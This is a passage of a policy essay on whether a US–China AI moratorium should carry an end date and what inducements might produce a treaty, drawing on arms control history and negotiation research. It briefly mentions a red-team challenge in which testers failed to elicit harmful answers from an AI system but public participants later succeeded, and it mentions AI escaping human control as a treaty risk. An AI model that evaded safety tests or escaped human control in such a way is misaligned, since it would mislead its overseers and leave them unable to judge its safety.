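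A government in that position has little reason to offer Pakistan something valuable in exchange for its agreement. The four could also negotiate outside the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan would have no veto. They haven't done so, perhaps because a treaty without India and Pakistan would add little to the moratoria they already observe. This is some evidence that the four feel less pressure to negotiate, but the moratoria probably aren't the main reason. The four stopped production because they had more material than they needed, and they would have felt as little pressure if they had kept a few plants running.

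The earlier race did not lead to a treaty either. The United States proposed a halt to production in the 1950s, while both superpowers were rapidly adding to their stocks, but the proposal failed. Pakistan's opposition is the best explanation for the deadlock since 2009, and the dispute over space weapons explains much of the deadlock in the decade before. The loss of pressure to negotiate may explain why the major powers have done so little to overcome either obstacle.

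### How much can four cases establish?

The cases are enough to disprove two simple rules. The Washington Conference shows that rivals can agree on deep cuts without pausing first, and the 1996 test ban shows that they can write a treaty while most of them are observing a pause. They can't tell us how much a pause changes the odds. Suppose that arms talks have a 50% chance of producing a treaty, and compare two possibilities: a pause has no effect on that chance, or it cuts it to 25%. These percentages are invented. The chances of each result in three independent cases with a pause would be:

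| Result | If a pause has no effect | If a pause halves the chance |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty in three cases | 37.5% | 42% |
| No treaty in three cases | 12.5% | 42% |

If the 1996 treaty counts as a success, one of the three cases produced a treaty, which is almost equally likely under both theories. But that treaty has not entered into force. Requiring entry into force leaves no successes, a result more than three times as likely if pauses do harm. The definition of success therefore matters more than anything else in the count.

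Even that comparison overstates the strength of the evidence, because the cases weren't independent. The same few governments took part in all of them, and memories of 1961 influenced the later talks. They are also famous cases, not a random sample. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing from August 1985 to February 1987, but the United States kept testing and no test ban followed. Adding his moratorium would make pauses look worse, although a unilateral pause is weak evidence about a mutual one.

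The nuclear powers could also tolerate an unverified pause because they kept their existing weapons. A few secret Soviet tests might have improved Soviet warheads, but the United States could still have retaliated. If a secret training run could give one country a decisive lead in AI, the other would have much more to fear from cheating. That fear might lead the two governments to agree on inspections quickly, or it might lead one of them to abandon the pause before the inspectors were ready.

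## Do deadlines produce agreements, and should an AI moratorium expire?

If a pause makes it too comfortable to go without a treaty, one remedy is to give the pause an end date. Both sides would know that the race will restart on that date unless they agree on something better. Negotiators respond to deadlines, but they also miss and postpone them, and an AI moratorium that lapsed on schedule might leave everyone worse off than one with no end date.

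### Why bargainers settle late

An early concession is risky because the other side may take it as a sign that more will follow. While plenty of time remains, a side loses little by waiting to see whether the other gives way first. Holding out puts the deal at risk only near the deadline. In one sample of civil lawsuits, 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of trial.

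Lawyers also learn new facts as a trial approaches, which could explain some of this delay. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker removed that complication in laboratory experiments published in 1988. Pairs of anonymous players bargained by computer over how to divide the chances of winning a prize. They had between 9 and 12 minutes, with no penalty for waiting until the deadline, but a pair that failed to agree in time got nothing. Roughly two fifths of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and about half of those came in the last five seconds. The terms varied with the size of the prizes and with what the players knew about each other, but agreements clustered near the deadline throughout.

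Game theorists model this kind of contest as a war of attrition, which Ken Hendricks, Andrew Weiss and Charles Wilson analysed in 1988. Suppose two sides are each waiting for the other to give way before a fixed date. If one side gives way alone, it gets *L* and the other gets a larger payoff, *W*. If both give way on the last day, each gets the average of *L* and *W*. If neither gives way by then, each gets *D*, which is less than *L*. Every month of waiting reduces each side's payoff by *c*.

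When both sides follow the same strategy, each gives way at a steady rate of *c*/(*W* − *L*) per month while the deadline is still far off. At that rate, the cost of waiting exactly balances the chance that the other side will yield. If the contest reaches the last day, each side gives way with probability

*p* = (*L* − *D*) / [(*L* − *D*) + (*W* − *L*)/2]

The other side's likely surrender on the last day is worth waiting for, so nobody gives way in the final stretch before it. That quiet period lasts *p*(*W* − *L*)/(2*c*) months. With invented values of 60 for *W*, 40 for *L* and 1 for *c*, the results depend on how bad it is to miss the deadline:

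| | Each side gets 0 if they miss the deadline | Each side gets 30 if they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given side gives way on the last day | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that neither gives way | 4% | 25% |
| Quiet period before the last day | 8 months | 5 months |

In this model, months of silence before a deadline don't mean the talks are failing. But the parties miss the deadline much more often when the consequences of missing it are bearable. The model assumes that both sides know the payoffs and that nobody can move the date, but diplomats can rarely count on either.

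### What happens when a negotiator reveals a deadline?

Many negotiators treat their own deadline as a weakness and hide it. One theoretical result is that two perfectly rational bargainers with secret deadlines will both wait until the first deadline arrives, because any earlier offer would reveal that its maker was in a hurry. The side whose time has run out then concedes everything.

In practice, keeping a deadline secret may be a mistake, because a final deadline for one side is a final deadline for both. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* gives the example of a house buyer whose favourable mortgage offer is about to expire. If the date passes, the buyer may have to look for somewhere cheaper, and the seller loses a keen customer.

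The psychologist Don Moore tested this idea in experiments published in 2004. Negotiators expected to do worse if they revealed a final deadline, but those who revealed it did better. Those who kept it secret rushed to make concessions before time ran out, while their opponents conceded slowly because they thought they had longer. Opponents who knew the deadline also conceded quickly.

Gino and Moore (2008), in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, reported that disclosure can strengthen even a negotiator in a weak position. What seems to be an earlier version of the study, *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, reports that disclosure helped regardless of how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. This result needs some caution. Moore has since stated that Francesca Gino ran the study and collected and analysed the data herself. Harvard revoked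 Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies. Moore's earlier experiments, which did not use Gino's data, point the same way.

If a government could sustain a pause only until a certain date, these results suggest that it should announce that date, as the United States did in 1992 with its cut-off for nuclear tests. But a date helps only if the other side also loses when it passes. A rival that wanted the pause to end would have no reason to hurry.

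Laboratory evidence on time pressure is mixed. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998) combined earlier studies and found that high time pressure led to more concessions and made agreement more likely. The effect on how people negotiated was larger in simple talks and weaker against a tough opponent. In a later experiment, *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher found that pressure hardly changed people's opening proposals or concessions but made them fail to agree more often, most of all when their first proposals clashed most. An AI treaty would be complicated, and the opening positions would probably be far apart, so neither result is very encouraging.

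### Do deadlines work in peace talks?

Pinfari studied time pressure in peace negotiations in his doctoral thesis, *Time to Agree* (2010). In a 2011 article, he compared 68 episodes of negotiation over territorial conflicts since the end of the Cold War. He scored each episode on how well it fit descriptions such as "high time pressure" or "durable settlement", then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly went with an outcome.

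He found that broad agreements can occur under time pressure, but that durable settlements occurred only when time pressure was low or absent. Pressure did the most harm when decisions were complex and many issues were on the table. This doesn't prove that deadlines make agreements fragile. Mediators may set deadlines mainly when talks are going badly or a war is getting worse, and settlements reached in those conditions might break down even without a deadline.

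Rebels are often divided, and Pinfari's case studies suggest that extra time can help them settle their own differences before they negotiate with the government. On Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, the rival local factions met in New Zealand in July 1997 to agree among themselves. They and the government then took until August 2001 to sign a full peace agreement. The agreement largely held, and in 2019 the islanders voted for independence in the referendum it had provided for. Governments negotiating over AI would need a similar chance to win the support of their own companies, armed forces and legislators.

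Short deadlines seem to work better when only one dispute remains. After three weeks of talks at Dayton in November 1995, the Bosnian parties had agreed on nearly everything except who would control the town of Brčko. When the Americans prepared to announce that the talks had failed, the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to send the question to arbitration. President Clinton tried to use time pressure again at Camp David in July 2000, when he was due to leave for a summit in Japan. But the Israelis and Palestinians still disagreed about Jerusalem, refugees and borders. His departure date passed, the talks resumed when he returned, and they ended without a deal.

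The Darfur talks show how badly an imposed deadline can go wrong. The African Union was mediating in Abuja, Nigeria, between Sudan's government and two rebel movements, the Justice and Equality Movement (JEM) and the Sudan Liberation Movement (SLM), which had split into two factions. Late in April 2006 the mediators handed the parties an 86-page agreement and gave them five days to accept it. They then extended the deadline in short steps. Sudan Tribune's *Two of three rebel groups refuse Darfur peace deal* (2006) reports that by the morning of 5 May both movements had defied the third in a series of 48-hour deadlines. Later that day the government and one SLM leader, Minni Minawi, signed, but the other SLM faction and JEM refused.

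Drawing on his own part in the mediation, Nathan (2006) criticised the African Union and its foreign partners in *No Ownership, No Peace* for treating signatures as genuine consent. According to Small Arms Survey's *No dialogue, no commitment*, the agreement required the government to disarm the Janjaweed militias before the rebels disarmed, but the government did not do so. Minawi himself returned to rebellion in late 2010.

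The deadlines put pressure on the mediators instead of the warring parties. The parties faced no penalty for missing them, as the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources points out, but the mediators had to obey the governments and donors who set them. Because the talks were always due to end in a few weeks, nobody saw any point in making a six-month plan. The charity compares the Darfur talks with those to end Mozambique's civil war, which took over two years, and with South Africa's negotiations, which took over four. More time might not have saved the Darfur talks, since Nathan also describes parties who were reluctant to negotiate at all. But a schedule that suits a negotiation's sponsors can leave the mediators too little time.

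### When does anyone believe a deadline?

A deadline exerts pressure only to the extent that the parties expect it to hold. Let *C* be what a party would lose if a pause expired without a treaty, and *e* the chance it gives to an extension. The pressure on that party is then

(1 − *e*) × *C*

If a party would lose 50 from expiry and thinks an extension is 80% likely, its expected loss from missing the deadline is only 0.2 × 50 = 10. The pressure to settle is therefore limited, and the party will make concessions worth at most 10 to avoid expiry.

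Every extension makes the next one look more likely. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. Someone who starts with no idea whether deadlines will hold, and then sees *n* out of *n* deadlines extended, should put the chance of another extension at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a party that would lose 50:

| Deadlines so far, all extended | Expected chance of another extension | Pressure |
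|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 10 |
| 4 | 83% | 8 |

The trade truce between the United States and China has followed this path. In May 2025, the two governments suspended most of their new tariffs for 90 days. They extended the suspension by another 90 days in August, by a year at Busan, and past January 2027 in Shenzhen. Officials kept meeting as each date approached, so the deadlines did get them to talk. But an extension was always easier than a permanent trade deal, and each one postponed the main disputes. Still, the flare-up before Busan came only a month before one of these deadlines, so nobody could be certain of an extension.

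An AI moratorium could easily go the same way. If both governments feared restarting the race, both would want an extension whenever the talks fell behind, and they might be right to want it. But if each could see that the other was afraid, the end date would put little pressure on them to finish.

### Why did New START expire without a successor?

Negotiators can make an end date more believable by limiting extensions in the agreement's text. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it only once, by up to five years.

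In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use New START's approaching end date to get a broader deal that included China, but China refused to join. The treaty was due to expire 16 days after Joe Biden took office. Two days before that date, he and President Putin extended it for the full five years, so both countries knew five years ahead that it would end on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired without a successor.

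In the formula, *e* was low, but so was *C*. Inspections had stopped in 2020, so the parties had little left to lose from expiry. Neither country needed many more warheads immediately, and each could still watch the other's missile silos by satellite. A new arms race was a real danger, but it was mostly years away, and leaders quarrelling over Ukraine could put it aside.

The previous treaty, START, also had an end date, in December 2009. Presidents Obama and Medvedev missed it, but they promised to keep to the spirit of the treaty and signed New START four months later. Both governments were trying to improve relations, and the expiry of START gave them a schedule. The expiry of New START had little effect because the two governments were barely cooperating.

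A deadline can fail even when it carries a harsh penalty that everyone believes will be imposed. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee of its members until late November to agree on a plan to reduce the budget deficit. If the committee failed, the law would impose about $1.2 trillion of automatic spending cuts, which both parties disliked. It failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. In *Racing the clock*, a study of deadlines in lawmaking, Farber finds that deadlines often speed up decisions only modestly and sometimes not at all. He also warns that deadlines with drastic penalties can encourage brinkmanship, which is relevant to an AI moratorium because restarting a dangerous race would be a drastic penalty.

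### Who should have to act for a moratorium to continue?

An end date on an interim pause would be meant to hurry negotiators towards a treaty. The treaty would also need some way to end, because its restrictions would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Drafters can choose from the same mechanisms for these two different problems.

The biggest choice is what happens if the parties can't agree. Suppose two countries must decide whether to continue a moratorium, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to. If the moratorium ends unless both vote to renew it, it has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of surviving. If it continues unless both vote to end it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. The first rule creates more pressure to negotiate but lets either country restart the race. The second lets either country keep the moratorium in force, though a country that feels trapped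 may cheat or walk out.

A renewal vote can also give weaker members some leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995, that decision let the members without nuclear weapons bargain for a test ban. Once the treaty was permanent, they could no longer use a renewal to ask for more.

Finke notes that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can always end a treaty if they all consent, even if it has no end clause. A single party may also be able to leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. He thinks this might apply if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties.

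### Could safety conditions replace a date?

An expiry date would end a moratorium whether or not AI had become safe. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would instead hold back superintelligence until researchers have developed proper safeguards, a wait of "potentially decades". Finke quotes three of its conditions for ending the halt: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. If, for illustration, each had an independent 50% chance of being in place after ten years, the chance of all three being in place would be 12.5%. Progress on one would probably help the others, so the combined chance would be somewhat higher, but a halt on these terms could still last a long time.

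That would suit Scher and colleagues, because their draft is already the treaty they want, but it would be a poor design for a short pause meant to push governments into writing one.

Finke surveyed eight existing arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies what would have to happen for the agreement to count as having done its job. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. He therefore had little precedent for his own comparison, in which he rates possible ways to relax or end AI limits:

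| Reason for relaxing or ending the limits | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Society and safety research are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
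| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgements, and some look generous. He acknowledges that existing models might cause no serious incidents for years, and that this wouldn't show that much stronger ones would be safe. Anyone who wanted the moratorium to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Better preparation comes closest to the purpose of the restrictions, but someone has to decide when it is good enough. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or accept more risk, and they would not want it to decide for them. The council could instead judge narrower technical questions, which would be easier to answer, but companies could also more easily get a favorable answer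 without making AI much safer.

Finke gives an example of how a narrow test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to find a strategy that would make an AI system give harmful answers to all ten questions on a list, and none succeeded. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had made passing the first test a condition for resuming development, development might have resumed too soon.

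Finke recommends a compromise in which limits on training would start at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed on binding cuts. Finke would put the restrictions first because AI develops much faster than ozone damage.

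This plan would give negotiators a deadline and something specific to finish by then. Its weakness is that a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. The organisation's work would still be useful, because other governments could point to reasonable conditions that the country had turned down. But that would only damage the country's reputation, which would matter little to it if it expected to win the race.

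### What would a right to withdraw do?

Most arms treaties let a country leave if it gives notice. Finke recommends a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could catch up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. A longer period would give the other members more time to respond, but a government in a hurry might ignore it.

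An unhappy party can also create a deadline, at a time it chooses, by giving notice of withdrawal. In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The notice led quickly to negotiations, but the negotiations rewarded the threat. North Korea left in January 2003, claiming that it owed only the one remaining day of notice, and many countries still don't accept that its withdrawal was valid.

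### Would an end date start a sprint?

Companies that expect a moratorium to end can spend its last months preparing to race. Finke warns that this could defeat the moratorium's purpose and that governments might have to extend the restrictions to preparations, which are harder to police. Everyone who wants to influence the renewal could also time their efforts around the expiry date.

Something like this happened to the Washington naval treaty. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in December 1936. The powers met in London during the notice period to negotiate a replacement, but Japan walked out in January 1936. Its navy was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, although the treaty's limit was 35,000. Construction began in November 1937, less than a year after the limits ended.

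AI developers could move much faster than shipbuilders. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would pass the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. If the moratorium covered only training and a company quadrupled its chips in the meantime, its first three-month training run afterwards could be four times as large as any three-month run it could have done before. A pause with a fixed end might therefore delay a dangerous model but lead to a bigger jump when it arrived.

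Preparing for expiry would also change the negotiations. The country with more idle chips would lose less from expiry and might even welcome it, so the deadline would mostly put pressure on the country that was behind. Each government would see the other's new data centres and have to guess whether they were insurance or a sign that it meant to leave the moratorium. If each concluded that the other meant to leave, both would expect the race to restart and prepare faster, which would also leave less time to respond to a secret breach.

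Governments could reduce the danger by limiting new chips and data centres as well as training. They could also relax the limits gradually. Finke prefers a series of increases in the training ceiling to a single end date, and Scher and colleagues would let members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. If the ceiling only tripled when a deadline passed, nobody could gain much from a sprint. But missing the deadline would also have milder consequences, so negotiators would have less reason to meet it.

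### Is the extra pressure worth the risk?

Someone deciding whether to put an end date on an AI moratorium has to compare the treaties it might bring about with the lapses it might cause. Suppose the chances of each outcome after five years are given by these invented figures.

| Outcome | No end date | End date |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals sign a treaty | 30% | 40% |
| The pause continues without a treaty | 63% | 48% |
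| The race resumes | 7% | 12% |

The end date makes a treaty ten percentage points more likely and a resumed race five points more likely. Setting the date is therefore better only if the harm of going from a continuing pause to a resumed race is less than twice the benefit of going from the pause to a treaty. People who think a race would probably end in disaster, and that a pause could hold for decades without a treaty, should reject the date. Those who expect an open-ended pause to be evaded or to collapse soon have more reason to accept it.

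If governments do want an end date, they can avoid one that falls just after an American presidential inauguration. New START came within two days of lapsing in 2021 partly because its end date did. An AI moratorium that came up for renewal a year after an inauguration would give a new president time to appoint negotiators and decide what to ask for.

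## Can an attractive deal replace a painful deadlock?

A deadline puts pressure on governments to agree to a treaty by making it more painful to go without one. They might agree without that pressure if the offer is good enough. Zartman calls such an offer a mutually enticing opportunity if both parties think it meets their needs and interests better than the status quo does.

An enticing opportunity is a particular set of terms, which the parties usually have to invent during the talks. It is more than a way out, which is only a sense that some solution exists. MIRI's draft treaty has specific terms, but it won't be an enticing opportunity until Washington and Beijing prefer it to what they have now.

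In *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman admits that this definition is soft and "conclusionary". An outsider can judge whether both parties ought to like a formula, but only their acceptance shows that they do. That makes the idea even harder to forecast with than the hurting stalemate, where analysts can at least measure casualties and costs.

### Opening talks and finishing them

An attractive opportunity could give opponents a reason to start negotiating even if their deadlock is merely tiring. Zartman says this might happen if each side thinks it can win more easily through a settlement than by fighting, if the dispute no longer seems worth the bad relations it causes, or if a mediator offers better relations with itself. He would like attractive opportunities to be a second route into negotiations, but he has found few examples.

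He gives attraction a much larger role in finishing talks, where he thinks an enticing opportunity is necessary, though not sufficient. In 2000 he wrote that the push of the stalemate has to be "replaced" by a pull, but in *Ripeness revisited* it has to be "accompanied" by one. Negotiators with a good formula can safely lose some pressure if attraction replaces pain, but not if it only accompanies it. The later wording is probably closer to what he means, because in both texts he also tells negotiators to keep the sense of stalemate alive during the talks.

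Siniša Vuković thinks the appeal of a deal deserves more weight. In his article in *Revisiting the “Ripeness” Debate* (2022), a special issue of the journal *Ethnopolitics*, he argues that a hurting stalemate and a way out can bring parties into negotiations but won't keep them committed. The six peace processes he studied with Sticher fit this view, because violence fell before each agreement. But almost any deal looks attractive to the people who have just signed it, so a proper test would need evidence of what they thought before signing.

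### Why is attraction so rarely enough?

Zartman explains the shortage of examples with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In later experiments they estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much.

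Suppose a deal requires each side to give up something worth 10 in return for something worth 15, and losses feel 2.25 times as large as equal gains. If the status quo is comfortable, both sides refuse, because the loss of 10 feels like 22.5 and outweighs the gain of 15. If the status quo is painful and the same terms would prevent losses of 15, both sides accept, because those losses feel like 33.75, which is more than the 22.5 for what they give up.

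Prospect theory also explains why pain can delay a settlement. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss. For example, many would rather take a 50% chance of losing 20 than lose 10 for sure. Zartman thinks this is why parties who have already invested heavily in a conflict escalate until they reach a painful deadlock. So pain makes concessions easier mainly after the gambles have failed. The experiments behind prospect theory tested individuals with modest stakes, and governments may behave differently.

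If governments do think this way, a halt to AI development would be harder for the United States to accept than for China, because the United States would see it as losing a lead it already has, while China would be giving up one it only hopes for.

### Madrid, Antarctica and the ozone layer

Zartman's one clear example of an attractive prospect bringing parties to talks is the Madrid conference on the Middle East, which began in October 1991 (he dates it to 1992). Israel met Syria, Lebanon and a joint Jordanian-Palestinian delegation, with the United States and the Soviet Union as hosts.

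Everyone had something to gain by attending. Israel got the direct talks with its neighbours that it had wanted for decades, and the Soviet Union restored diplomatic relations with it that month. The Palestinians got a place at an international conference. Syria was losing its Soviet patron and wanted better relations with Washington. This fits Zartman's idea that a mediator can offer its own friendship.

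But there was also a lot of pain. The Palestinian uprising had been going on for nearly four years. The Palestine Liberation Organization had backed Iraq in the Gulf War and lost its funding from the Gulf states. President Bush had asked Congress to delay $10 billion in loan guarantees that Israel wanted for housing immigrants. Both attraction and pressure therefore brought the parties to Madrid, and much of the pressure came from the hosts.

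The attractions also mostly rewarded attendance. After Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir lost the 1992 election, an Israeli newspaper quoted him as saying he would have dragged the talks out for ten years. The Israeli and Palestinian delegations reached no agreement in the talks that followed Madrid, and the 1993 Oslo accord came from a separate secret channel. Israel and Jordan did sign a peace treaty in 1994. No outside power could play the American role in AI talks, because there isn't one whose friendship both the United States and China badly want.

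The 1959 Antarctic Treaty is a better example of an attractive deal. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, but the dispute was doing little harm to anyone. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, had just cooperated there during the International Geophysical Year, and they wanted the research to continue. They also worried about a future contest for military bases. The treaty banned military activity and nuclear explosions, and it left every claim unchanged, so no government had to surrender one.

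So an attractive deal and some fear of the future drew the parties in, without a hurting stalemate. Zartman allows that problem-solving can be fairly easy while a conflict is still at a low level. The small prize also helped, since nobody then expected to make much money from Antarctica. The treaty let each of its original members send inspectors anywhere on the continent at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this while refusing to let more than a few inspectors look for nuclear tests at home, where it had much more to hide. When it comes to inspections, an AI treaty would resemble the test ban more than the Antarctic Treaty.

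The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so fear helped bring governments in, but they weren't stuck in a painful contest that each had tried to win.

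The gains were unusually large. American officials estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. They put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, could develop substitutes and expected regulation at home anyway, so it supported international limits that would also bind its competitors.

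The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help poorer countries switch. China and India joined within two years. Governments therefore used aid and a trade penalty as well as fear and profit.

An AI agreement could copy the CFC treaty's aid and penalty more easily than its opportunity for profit. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but no AI company yet has a substitute for frontier training that would satisfy its investors. A reliable method for building safe AI might become one.

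### What could the United States and China offer each other?

The official AI talks of 2026 seem to have begun because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked officials into opening a dialogue", according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* For the talks to produce an agreement, the attraction of a deal would have to play a larger part. The table lists five things that might appeal to both countries. Its judgements are inferred from the proposals below and from Zartman's theory.

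| Inducement | Who gains | What it would cost to grant | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Both | Admitting failures that a rival could exploit | A limited agreement |
| Joint defence against criminals and terrorists | Both | Sharing defensive tools (US), restricting open models (China) | A limited agreement, perhaps with rules on releasing models |
| Chips and markets | China, and American exporters | Part of the American lead | A limited agreement, or a halt if inspectors can see how the chips are used |
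| Shared benefits | Mostly the country that is behind | Part of the leader's commercial advantage | Either |
| Savings on the race | Whoever doubts that the spending will pay off | Little to the rival, but investors lose expected profits | A halt or a low limit on training |

#### Warnings and joint defence

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, two weeks before Xi's state visit in September, proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The two governments agreed on an incident channel that month. It could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government may hesitate to send an alert, because it would reveal to a rival which system has failed. The other side may also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American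 counterpart called in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Both governments also say they want to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Bessent's promise in May of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

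A deal is difficult because the most useful measures would hurt one side more. Almost all Chinese models are open, so a criminal can download one and remove its safeguards. But China relies on open models to spread its technology abroad, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect it to see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold it back. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. None was Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Access would be attractive to China, but the same model could help it attack American networks.

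Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, argued that dialogue lets the United States learn about China's AI vulnerabilities and perhaps "how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less in talks.

#### Chips and markets

China may no longer want American chips enough to accept restraint in exchange for them, although they seem an obvious thing to offer. AsiaOne reported that, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that tighter controls only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. If the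 commentators are right, access to American chips will be worth less to China each year.

A chip deal could also undermine the agreement it helped secure, since more chips would let China train larger models if it cheated or the agreement ended. This would be less of a problem if the chips went to data centres where inspectors could check that they only ran existing models.

MacCarthy and Schonander oppose offering China chips in exchange for limits on its open models, and they want export controls kept out of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants to keep export controls separate, but he thinks the talks should aim for some constraints on AI in both countries. He would have to offer China something else in return.

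Access to other markets is a weaker incentive because China can get it without an AI agreement. The two governments are already negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, apparently without conditions about AI.

#### Shared benefits and savings

Official and academic statements in both countries mention AI's benefits, but usually vaguely. For example, a June report by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), says that AI should serve humanity's "shared well-being" and that the two countries should work together towards this.

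The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China both publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It argues that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might gain by publishing even if China didn't, because safer Chinese models would protect Americans too. The Montreal Protocol was similar, in that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if other countries didn't. However, the research may give a competitive advantage, because methods for making AI obedient also make it easier to sell. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

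Sharing profits or jointly owning a frontier project would be a larger inducement, and a larger sacrifice for the leader. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, since it promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. But those countries weren't ahead in the arms race, and the nuclear powers kept their own weapons. A halt would also leave less to share. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that slowing AI could mean giving up faster economic growth and other benefits.

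Saving money is the one inducement that works better with a halt than with a limited agreement, because hotlines and joint testing wouldn't reduce the cost of the race. Goldman Sachs estimated that American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Savings helped produce the naval treaty of 1922, but taxpayers were paying for the battleships it limited. Private investors are paying for most American data centres, and they would see a halt as a loss unless they already doubted they would profit.

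### Do the two countries have to trade at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander think neither government should make concessions in these talks. Officials would exchange what they know about testing and controlling AI models, and each country would adopt whatever helped it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander's model is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which each government supported for its own reasons.

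This approach avoids most of the problems with inducements. It requires little trust, and nobody has to work out what a concession is worth. But it can't produce a halt unless each country would stop alone. On 8 September Bessent gave the usual reason not to: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this could be good news, because a Chinese offer to stop would remove his stated objection. But he may have others, since he also considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

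China's position is no easier to combine with a halt. In a post that many observers took as a list of conditions for the September talks, its state broadcaster, CCTV, asked the two sides to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". CCTV also wanted the United States to investigate its own AI companies before asking China to restrict models. The second condition might be easy to meet, since several American states are already investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

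The first condition suits the post's suggestion of joint testing for dangerous abilities. But a halt would stop useful models along with dangerous ones, so Chinese officials could easily conclude that its real purpose was to preserve the American lead.

### The prize for winning

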